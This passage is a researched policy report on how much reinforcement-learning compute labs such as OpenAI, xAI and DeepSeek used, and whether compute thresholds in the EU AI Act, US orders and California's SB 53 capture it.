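# What AI labs disclosed about reinforcement learning compute, and what it means for regulatory compute thresholds

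## How training compute is counted and what the thresholds cover

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. Lawmakers have used training compute to decide which models to regulate, by setting a threshold such as 10^25 FLOP. The developer of a model that exceeds the threshold takes on duties such as notifying a regulator, testing the model for dangerous abilities or publishing an account of its risks.

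For years nearly all training compute went into one stage, pretraining. Since late 2024 developers have put growing amounts into a later stage, reinforcement learning (RL), and OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek have each given some indication of how much. The European Union's AI Act, US Executive Order 14110 (which President Trump revoked in January 2025) and California's SB 53 all set thresholds on training compute, and none of them limits the count to pretraining. Some analysts concluded that the thresholds cover the wrong stage and will miss models whose abilities come from RL, but their argument rests partly on a mistake about what the rules count.

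### The stages of training

A language model begins as a very large set of numbers, called parameters, with more or less random values. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token (a word or fragment of a word) in an enormous body of text. After every batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. Even small models now train on a great deal of text, in some cases 36 trillion tokens for a model with fewer than two billion parameters.

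Post-training is all training after pretraining. It usually starts with fine-tuning on examples, in which the model learns to imitate good answers written by people or other models. RL tends to come next. The model receives a task, such as a mathematics problem or a bug to fix, and generates multiple attempts, called rollouts. A grader scores them. The grader may be a simple check of the final answer, or a second model (a reward model) trained to predict which answers people prefer. The software then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely, and the updated model tries again.

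Early RL on chatbots mostly used human preferences to make answers more helpful, and it took little compute. Newer RL has models write long chains of reasoning on problems with checkable answers. A single attempt, or rollout, can run to thousands of tokens, and a developer may sample many rollouts for each problem, so compute use grows quickly.

Training thresholds leave out inference compute, which the model uses to answer users once training ends. But generating a rollout is the same kind of work as answering a user, so it isn't obvious at first that rollouts should count toward training compute.

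### From tokens to FLOP

The standard estimate for pretraining appears in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025):

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP that training takes per parameter for each token. Predicting the token (the forward pass) takes about 2, roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how each parameter should change (the backward pass) takes about 4 more. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters is trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

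RL needs two terms, because generating a token takes only the forward pass while learning from it takes both:

RL compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens generated + 6 × parameters × tokens trained on

The two token counts often differ. If every attempt at a problem succeeds, or every attempt fails, the software can't use the scores to favor one attempt over another. The developer may then discard those rollouts, although generating them still took 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

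Pretraining a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just short of the European threshold of 10^25. If the model then generates 2 trillion tokens of rollouts, generation adds 0.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Training on all of those tokens adds another 1.2 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.06 × 10^25, which exceeds the threshold. If the developer trains on only a quarter of the tokens, the total is 0.97 × 10^25, which is below the threshold.

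Both formulas are approximations. They fit dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so for those the parameter count should include only the active ones. The formulas also omit the computation that relates each token to all the earlier ones. This computation is negligible for short texts in a large model, but it grows with length, so the formulas somewhat underestimate compute for very long rollouts.

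### Why GPU-hours can mislead

Developers don't always describe their training in FLOP. Some give GPU-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran. The Commission's guidelines include a formula for converting one into the other:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that the job achieves. The guidelines give two examples, a model trained for 200,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's A100 and another trained for 370,000 on the newer H100. At an assumed utilisation of 50% for both, the first took about 10^23 FLOP and the second about 6.5 × 10^23. The second used about six times the compute in less than twice the hours because the H100 has a higher peak speed.

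Differences in utilisation can produce the same kind of gap on identical chips. In pretraining the text already exists, so the hardware can process thousands of tokens in parallel and keep its arithmetic units busy. In a rollout, the model generates one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. For each step the chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory, and the arithmetic units sit idle for much of that time. Running many rollouts together helps, though a few very long ones can leave chips idle at the end of a batch. If pretraining ran at 40% utilisation and generation at 10% (illustrative figures), an hour of generation would yield a quarter as many FLOP as an hour of pretraining.

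Numerical precision can have the opposite effect. Chips perform more operations per second when they work with less precise numbers, and the Commission counts every operation equally regardless of precision. Equal GPU-hours for RL and pretraining therefore don't imply equal FLOP. The ratio of RL to pretraining FLOP could be well below one, and outsiders can't tell how far below without the utilisation figures.

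### Why lawmakers chose compute

Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, gave the fullest defence of these thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argued that training compute was the best available way to pick out models for regulators to look at. A developer can estimate it before training from the model's design and the amount of data, and has to do so anyway to plan its budget. Afterwards, a cloud provider can confirm how much hardware the developer used without seeing the code or the data. Compute is also a single number that means the same thing at every firm, whereas a developer might tune a model's benchmark score to stay out of scope.

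By their estimate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP cost around $70 million and one of 10^25 FLOP around $7 million, so a threshold in that range also has the advantage of sparing universities and small companies.

Heim and Koessler called training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to lower a model's loss (its prediction error), lower loss tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk, but each link is imprecise and the imprecision accumulates. A threshold will therefore capture some harmless models and may miss some harmful ones. They concluded that it should serve as a first filter. Crossing it should oblige the developer to notify the authorities and test the model, and the test results should then determine which safeguards the model needs. EU law already takes a similar approach to large online platforms, which must assess their risks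 once they reach 45 million monthly users, regardless of their other characteristics.

Heim and Koessler recommended that regulators set thresholds on pretraining compute alone and leave out post-training, for three reasons. First, the known scaling laws related performance to pretraining compute. Second, fine-tuning usually used only around 1% as much compute as pretraining, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Third, developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so measuring the compute each time would be a heavy burden.

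They made this recommendation while accepting that post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. They proposed that evaluators test the enhanced model once the filter had flagged it, which works only if the filter does flag it. The 1% figure is now out of date, and the worry about endless re-measurement hardly applies to one large RL run that a developer plans and budgets much as it does pretraining.

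### What each rule counts

Heim and Koessler were arguing against the EU's approach, which was already broader. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, when the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus changed other parts of the Act but left this wording in place, as the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page shows. The trade group CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, had complained that the proposed amendments failed to raise an "outdated compute threshold" (Euronews, 2025).

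Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, defines "cumulative" compute as including the compute used for methods that enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. It does not mention RL, but the list is open-ended. The European Commission's guidelines generalize this, saying that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and in particular any that directly contributes to updating its parameters.

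The guidelines' passage on synthetic data is the relevant one for rollouts. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Rollouts closely fit that description, although the passage doesn't mention them. The rules apply to the parts of an RL project roughly as follows.

| Computation | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Updating the model on its rollouts | Yes |
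| Generating rollouts, including discarded ones | Very probably, by the rule on synthetic data |
| Training a reward model to score rollouts | No |
| Testing the model for capabilities or risks | No |
| Exploratory experiments that only teach the staff something | No |
| Training a parent model whose abilities the new model inherits by distillation | No |

The last row leaves a gap. Distillation trains one model to imitate another, so a developer could use a lot of RL compute to train a large model, distil it into a small one, and leave the large model's training compute out of the small model's total.

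A developer must estimate a model's cumulative training compute before the large pretraining run begins. If the estimate is below 10^25, the developer must keep tracking compute after pretraining, for the rest of the model's life, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed or will cross the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30%, which is wide enough to cover the difference between the two outcomes in the invented case above. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

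The American order gave much less detail. Executive Order 14110 required reports on any model "trained using a quantity of computing power greater than" 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, without naming any stage of training (Federal Register, 2023). The Commerce Department's proposed rule to carry out the order defined training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power" and gave RL from human feedback as an example (Federal Register, 2024).

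That proposal applied its 10^26 threshold to a "training run" without making clear whether pretraining and a later RL stage counted as one run or two. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and 4 × 10^25 for RL could have argued that neither run crossed the threshold. Of all these texts, the proposal comes closest to having the flaw that critics describe, but it had little chance to have an effect because the order behind it was revoked four months later. That order's successor in this area, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, no longer uses compute as the test. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service report, says that the new order calls for classified benchmarks of cyber capability to identify the models it covers, and that developers take part voluntarily.

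California's law is the clearest about what counts as training compute. *California SB 53* (2025), as enacted, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and requires the count to include the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. On any ordinary reading, the compute used for RL includes generating rollouts, so the European question about synthetic data hardly arises.

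SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definition. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. RL makes coverage harder to predict than it was in 2024, because a developer can extend an RL run for as long as the model keeps improving, and may not know at the outset how much compute it will use in total.

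## What OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek and others said about RL compute

OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek all described their RL compute without giving a figure in FLOP. OpenAI and xAI gave multiples of quantities they did not disclose. DeepSeek gave GPU-hours, which outsiders can convert to FLOP with a few assumptions. The number of hours was far lower than outsiders had guessed.

### OpenAI's o3

OpenAI (2025) launched o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on 16 April. In a passage of the launch post about scaling RL, the company wrote that it had "pushed an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning". OpenAI gave no baseline for these tenfold increases, though o1, its previous full-size reasoning model, is the obvious one. The increase in inference-time reasoning is separate from the increase in training compute.

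At the launch livestream, OpenAI showed a chart of scores on AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students, against compute. On the chart, the final version of o3 was at ten times the compute of o1. The presenters didn't explain what kind of compute the axis measured.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks how much compute goes into AI models, thinks the axis almost certainly showed RL compute alone. The earliest version of o1 on the chart had about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored around 25% on AIME, a mathematics contest that leading models did poorly on until late 2024. If the axis showed total compute and o3 had taken 10^26 FLOP (an invented figure), that version of o1 would have taken 10^22, less than the 3.8-billion-parameter model in the European Commission's worked example. A model with so little training would probably be very bad at contest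 mathematics. OpenAI would also have had to train a series of o1 models and abandon most of them early in pretraining. If the axis showed RL compute, every model on the chart could have started from a fully pretrained model, and the ones on the left had very little RL.

OpenAI gave no absolute figure for either model, so outsiders can't tell how much the tenfold increase in RL compute added to o3's total training compute. If o1's RL used 2% as much compute as its pretraining, and o3's used 20% on a similar base model, the total would have risen by less than a fifth. If the figures were 10% and 100%, it would have nearly doubled. Epoch adds that outsiders don't know how OpenAI measures training compute for these models, or how much additional compute it used for experiments before the main run.

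### xAI's Grok 4

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, went further three months later. In the launch post of 9 July, xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the company said it had used Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 GPUs, to run RL "at pretraining scale". The run took "over an order of magnitude more compute than had been used previously". The Information, a technology news site, reported a more specific version of the claim, that xAI had spent ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. A slide at the launch livestream also showed the two models with equal pretraining.

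Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder, said on the livestream that Colossus had provided ten times more RL compute than any rival model had used, according to the trade publication R&D World. OpenAI had given no absolute figure for o3, so it's hard to see how Ba could have known this.

xAI's post doesn't give the unit in which RL matched pretraining. "Pretraining scale" could mean equal FLOP, equal GPU-hours or equal spending, or just a run on the same enormous cluster. If RL took as many FLOP as pretraining, it doubled the cumulative count. If it took as many GPU-hours but got only a quarter as many FLOP out of each one, it added 25%. The post also mentions a sixfold improvement in the "compute efficiency" of training, which could mean more arithmetic from each chip or more learning from each FLOP. Only the first would change the conversion from hours to FLOP.

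Taken at face value, xAI's claims also imply a ratio for Grok 3. If Grok 4 used as much compute for RL as for pretraining, and ten times as much for RL as Grok 3 did, and both models had the same amount of pretraining, then Grok 3's RL took about 10% as much compute as its pretraining. Total training compute would then have risen by about 80% from Grok 3 to Grok 4, from 1.1 to 2 times the pretraining compute.

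That seems inconsistent with what Musk said at the launch. R&D World quotes him as saying that Grok 4 had "100 times more training than Grok 2", with a tenfold increase from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and another from Grok 3 to Grok 4. If the other claims are right, RL compute rose tenfold between Grok 3 and Grok 4, but total compute can't have. The figure of 100 therefore seems to multiply growth in one quantity by growth in another, so it shouldn't be used to estimate Grok 4's cumulative compute.

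### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. It put a price on the training only in September, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. The January version had no such figure, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. The details are in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025):

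| Stage | Hardware and time | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 512 H800 chips, about 198 hours | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating data for fine-tuning | Not given | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 512 H800 chips, about 80 hours | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by applying RL directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3. It then started again from the base model, fine-tuned it on examples that included cleaned-up R1-Zero outputs, and applied RL to get R1. The $2 is an assumed rental price for an H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market.

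The $294,000 total excludes DeepSeek's preparatory experiments on a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model, which used A100 chips. The largest omission is the cost of the base model, which Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts at about $6 million. Headlines that gave the model's cost as $294,000 therefore left out about 95% of the training cost.

Converting the hours to FLOP requires an assumption about utilisation. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* provides the inputs for a first estimate. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the standard formula (Epoch rounds this to 3 × 10^24). Pretraining took 2.66 million H800-hours, so each hour yielded about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP, or 23% of the chip's peak speed. If utilisation was the same for R1, its 147,000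 hours come to 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or 5.5% of pretraining compute.

Epoch had made a much higher estimate before DeepSeek published its hours. It put the RL for R1-Zero alone at 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, about 20% of pretraining, by multiplying these quantities:

8,000 steps × 1,024 questions × 64 answers × 4,000 tokens × 37 billion parameters × 8 FLOP

DeepSeek had not disclosed how many questions and answers it used at each training step, so Epoch took the numbers from an earlier DeepSeek paper and called them the biggest source of uncertainty in its calculation.

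The disclosed GPU-hours rule out that estimate. Performing 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP in 101,000 GPU-hours would require each chip to average about 1.7 × 10^15 FLOP per second, more than the 1.5 × 10^15 that Epoch gives as the H800's peak.

The updated version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) shows that Epoch's estimate assumed too many answers. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers to each, and training ran for 10,400 steps, for a total of 5.3 million answers. Epoch's inputs imply 524 million, about a hundred times as many.

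This also suggests that 5.5% is too high as a share of FLOP. DeepSeek capped answers at 32,768 tokens and doubled the cap after step 8,200, but most answers were much shorter. Epoch puts R1-Zero's average answer at roughly 8,000 tokens by the end of training. If answers had averaged that length over the whole run, the model would have generated 43 billion tokens. Generating these tokens and training on them would take between 1 and 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or around half a percent of pretraining compute. The chips would then have run at only 2% to 3% of their peak speed.

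Epoch had dismissed even 5% as unrealistically low for RL, but DeepSeek's schedule makes a figure that low more plausible. The model generated 8,192 answers at a time, enough for 16 steps, so the whole run needed 650 rounds of generation. The run took 198 hours, or about 18 minutes per round, including the updates to the model. Epoch reports that DeepSeek served R1 to users at around 50 tokens per second. At that speed, an answer that reaches the 32,768-token cap takes 11 minutes, and one that reaches the later cap takes 22. One such answer among the 8,192 is enough to leave most of the chips idle, though DeepSeek used a method that speeds up the longest answers, so the real waits were probably shorter.

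R1's post-training took about 5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining and probably at most 1% as many FLOP. GPU-hours are the better guide to what DeepSeek paid, but a compute threshold would be measured in FLOP.

The correction also changes estimates for o3. OpenAI gave no absolute figure, so Epoch suggested R1 as a possible baseline for o1, since the two had similar benchmark scores. If o1 used 6 × 10^23 FLOP for RL, o3 would have used 6 × 10^24. Starting from R1's disclosed hours instead gives about 2 × 10^24 for o3, and starting from its token count gives about 2 × 10^23. Epoch warned that o1 is probably larger than R1 and that the two companies' training may differ in efficiency, so all three figures are guesses. They span a factor of 30, and the highest rests on an estimate that DeepSeek's own numbers contradict.

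### Smaller models and Anthropic's hints

Epoch also looked at two reasoning models from developers that published more details. Nvidia reported 140,000 H100-hours for the RL stage of Llama-Nemotron Ultra, a 253-billion-parameter model. Assuming 30% utilisation, Epoch converted this to about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If Nvidia's chips were idle as much as DeepSeek's apparently were, the true figure would be closer to a tenth of that.

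Nvidia built the model from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose pretraining took 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch estimates that RL added about 0.4% to that. DeepSeek used almost exactly as many GPU-hours as Nvidia for RL on R1 and R1-Zero combined, but the equivalent calculation gives about 5%. The ratios differ almost entirely because Meta used about 12 times as much compute for pretraining as DeepSeek did, so a low ratio can reflect either a small RL run or a very large pretraining run.

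Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, with 14 billion parameters, had a far smaller RL stage. It ran for 90 steps, each with 64 problems and 8 attempts at each problem. Epoch estimated from a chart that the attempts averaged about 10,000 tokens, which gives 460 million tokens in total and roughly 4 × 10^19 FLOP. That is less than 0.01% of the model's pretraining compute.

Before RL, Nvidia and Microsoft fine-tuned their models on reasoning written by other models, including DeepSeek-R1 in Nvidia's case and OpenAI's o3-mini in Microsoft's. Some of what their models learned therefore came from RL that other companies had run, and these ratios don't include that compute. Epoch concluded that neither model is much evidence of how much RL compute o1 or o3 needed, since OpenAI had no stronger model's reasoning to train on.

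Anthropic has given only hints about its RL compute. In a January 2025 essay that Epoch quotes, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that companies' spending on RL was "small for all players", and that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was "enough to get huge gains". He expected companies to raise their spending quickly to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions. Epoch couldn't tell whether the two smaller sums described real models or were examples, and Amodei could only guess at what competitors spent. Still, the $294,000 figure that DeepSeek published eight months later falls between those two sums.

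Anthropic has since published more about its compute, but it has mostly divided the total by categories other than RL. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) covers compute allocation as one of three subjects. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports two of the paper's figures for the week of 13 to 20 July. Safety work used about 6% of the company's AI research and development compute, and research driven by AI used about 12%. An RL run could fall into either category or neither.

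Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. These figures show how much Anthropic spends on developing models, but not how that spending divides between pretraining and RL. In December the company also published a curve of its models' pretraining loss, but Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that this loss does not depend on RL.

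### How large RL was next to pretraining

Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* puts pretraining at 90% to 99% of all training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, so everything after pretraining used 1% to 11% as much compute as pretraining did. Most estimates for individual models do not exceed that range, and several fall below it. Grok 4 is the exception and the only model here whose developer stated the ratio.

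| Model | RL compute relative to pretraining | Unit | Disclosed or estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical model when the EU drafted the AI Act | 1% to 11%, including all other post-training | FLOP | Estimated, from Epoch AI's shares |
| OpenAI o3 | Unknown; ten times o1's RL compute | Not given | Multiple disclosed, ratio not |
| xAI Grok 3 | About 10% | Not given | Estimated, from xAI's claims about Grok 4 |
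| xAI Grok 4 | About 100% ("pretraining scale") | Not given | Disclosed by xAI |
| DeepSeek R1-Zero, early estimate | About 20% | FLOP | Estimated by Epoch AI; DeepSeek's hours rule it out |
| DeepSeek R1, including R1-Zero | About 5% | GPU-hours | Estimated, from hours DeepSeek disclosed |
| DeepSeek R1, including R1-Zero | About 1% or less | FLOP | Estimated, from disclosed steps and an assumed answer length |
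| Nvidia Llama-Nemotron Ultra | About 0.4% | FLOP | Estimated by Epoch AI, from disclosed hours |
| Microsoft Phi-4-reasoning | Less than 0.01% | FLOP | Estimated by Epoch AI, from disclosed steps |

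## Evidence that RL raised capability without more pretraining

OpenAI's models became far more capable between 2024 and late 2025 while their pretraining barely improved. Analysts inferred this in 2025 from benchmark scores and guesses about compute, and data that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 largely confirmed their inference. It is less clear whether a FLOP of RL raises capability more than a FLOP of pretraining. It almost certainly did for the first reasoning models, but part of their gain came from reasoning for longer, and the advantage shrinks as RL runs grow.

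### The case in 2025

Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o1. GPT-4o, which answers without a long stretch of reasoning, scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 50% on MATH Level 5, the hardest tier of a collection of contest problems. At its high-effort setting, o1 scored 77% and 95%. Epoch thought that o1's reasoning training had probably used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. It argued that spending the same compute on more pretraining would barely have changed the scores.

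OpenAI had not said whether it built o1 from GPT-4o or how much compute o1's RL took, so Epoch used its best guesses for both. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* also had to guess which base model (the product of pretraining) each OpenAI release was built on, because the company keeps that secret. If o1 had started from a better base model than GPT-4o's, some of its improvement over GPT-4o would have come from pretraining.

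DeepSeek's R1-Zero was better evidence, because DeepSeek applied RL directly to a known base model. Epoch AI reports that the model's score on the 2024 AIME contest rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 RL steps (DeepSeek reports a starting score of 15.6%). The RL took about 4% as many GPU-hours as pretraining. Epoch had earlier estimated that it used a fifth as much compute as pretraining, so the evidence is stronger than it first appeared.

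AIME exaggerates the gain, though, because DeepSeek's RL used many similar problems. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives DeepSeek-V3, the same base model with ordinary post-training, 133.1 and R1 139.7. The best non-reasoning models were improving by about 6 points a year, so the 6.6-point difference equals roughly a year of progress. That is still a large gain for training that took about 5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining.

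Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) provides a third comparison. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, combined a very large pretraining run with conventional post-training. GPT-5 followed in August and beat it at coding, search and much else, very likely with less training compute. Epoch explained that developers had typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, and that new RL methods let them cut pretraining about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training now matched the performance that had previously taken $200 million and $2 million.

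Those dollar figures were illustrative, and Epoch called the tenfold saving a rough estimate, based on limited data, that varies by benchmark. The comparison also covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included.

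### What the loss data added

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He hoped that labs would base shared safety limits on pretraining loss. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's curve.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text it hasn't seen. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that it is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each correct next token. A loss of 0.904 means a typical probability of about 40% for the correct token, and a loss of 0.876 means about 42%. RL happens after pretraining, so it can't affect this loss. Longer reasoning doesn't lower it either, according to OpenAI's post as summarised in overfeed.news' *OpenAI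 publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's own version of the capability index. The losses and Anthropic scores below come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report on his post. The last column gives Epoch AI's scores for the same models, with 90% confidence intervals.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch's index |
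|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 (124.2–130.7) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 (145.3–148.5) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 (134.9–139.4) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 | 130 (fixed point of the scale) |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 | 134.3 (129.9–138.7) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 | 141.8 (139.7–143.1) |

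*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) and the Chinese report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) give the same Anthropic scores for the OpenAI models they mention. Epoch's scores are all within two points of Anthropic's. The two indexes use similar methods, so their agreement is a check on the scores but little evidence of how well any such index measures capability.

The matching losses for GPT-4o and o1 suggest that Epoch's guess about o1's base model is right, since two different base models would be unlikely to tie to three decimal places. The loss for o3 is lower by 0.002, far too little to explain a 22-point gain. GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o's loss by 14 times as much and gained only 10 points.

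The pattern continued after o3. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being released almost three years apart, as do GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5. On Epoch's index, GPT-5.2 scores 27 points higher than GPT-4, and GPT-5.5 scores 21 points higher than GPT-4.5. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5's greater size, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

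Anthropic's models show a similar but smaller effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the company's first reasoning model. The October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, nicknamed "Claude 3.6 Sonnet", had already gained 3 points without long reasoning, so other kinds of post-training also helped.

None of this lets anyone rank OpenAI's pretraining against Anthropic's. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that each lab measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. The data matters because some text is easier to predict, and OpenAI tests its models on code from its own codebase. The units differ because labs split text into tokens differently. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 904, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, their average losses per token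 are 0.904 and 1.13.

The same problem can arise within one lab too. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart doesn't correct for a change of tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That could distort the comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-5.2, but not comparisons among GPT-4o, o1 and o3, which all came after the change.

The loss data also lack the number that the per-FLOP claim most needs. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which OpenAI did not provide. A rough test is still possible. GPT-4.5's pretraining was about ten times larger than its predecessors', according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. If GPT-4o was one of those predecessors in scale, then ten times the pretraining bought about 10 points on Anthropic's index. Assuming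 each further tenfold increase buys the same:

- 10% more pretraining would have added about 0.4 points to GPT-4o's score.
- Doubling its pretraining would have added about 3.
- Matching o1's 15.5-point gain would have taken about 35 times the pretraining.

So o1's exact RL compute hardly matters here. Even if its RL had used as much compute as all of GPT-4o's pretraining, which nobody believes, it would have raised capability about five times as much as using the same compute for pretraining. The calculation's weakness is that it leaves out the extra compute o1 uses to answer each question.

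### How much of the gain came from longer reasoning

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, tried to separate what RL adds by itself from what a model gains by reasoning for longer. He plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's benchmark scores at different reasoning limits against the number of tokens it produced, and used the plot to estimate its score if it produced no more tokens than Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Any lead over 3.6 at that length comes from training alone. The rest of 3.7's lead comes from longer reasoning, which used up to 30 times as many tokens.

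| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The method assumes that 3.6 and 3.7 share a base model, and their similar losses now support that assumption. The evidence still comes from only one pair of models on three benchmarks. Two Epoch researchers had earlier used the same data to attribute about half the gain to RL and about half to longer reasoning.

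Longer reasoning is partly a result of RL, since a model without it can't do much with 30 times as many tokens. But the developer or its customers must pay for those tokens in every answer. Better pretraining has a high one-time cost, although a larger model also costs more to run. Comparing training FLOP alone therefore understates the cost of RL.

Epoch AI allowed that data and algorithms, rather than more RL compute, might explain most of the progress in reasoning models. AI Futures Project describes OpenAI's reasoning training as some mixture of RL on automatically graded problems and fine-tuning on high-quality data. Equal losses rule out a better base model, but they don't show how much each part of the developer's later work contributed.

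Distillation complicates these comparisons most, because the stronger model's compute isn't counted in the total for the model trained to imitate it. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. If OpenAI trained GPT-5 partly on text from a larger model, the comparison with GPT-4.5 understates the compute that went into GPT-5. This problem affects R1-Zero less, because DeepSeek gave it no worked solutions to imitate between pretraining and RL.

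Timing offers some separate evidence that RL caused the gains. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. The match is loose, since OpenAI released its first reasoning models that September. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist noticed in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, still active in November 2026) that only OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024. Anthropic's improvement accelerated by a similar factor only in late 2025.

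An industry-wide cause, such as better chips, should have affected both companies at about the same time. nostalgebraist suggests that each company sped up when it began large-scale RL. Others attribute Anthropic's later acceleration to coding agents that help with its research, and we can't tell from the index which explanation is right.

### Why the early gains were cheap

Ord also argues that RL scales very badly, and that its early gains seemed to need little compute only because developers started from almost none. He begins with two charts that OpenAI published with o1, which plot AIME scores against RL compute and inference compute on logarithmic scales. Increasing inference compute about a hundredfold raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%. The same increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, around half as many percentage points.

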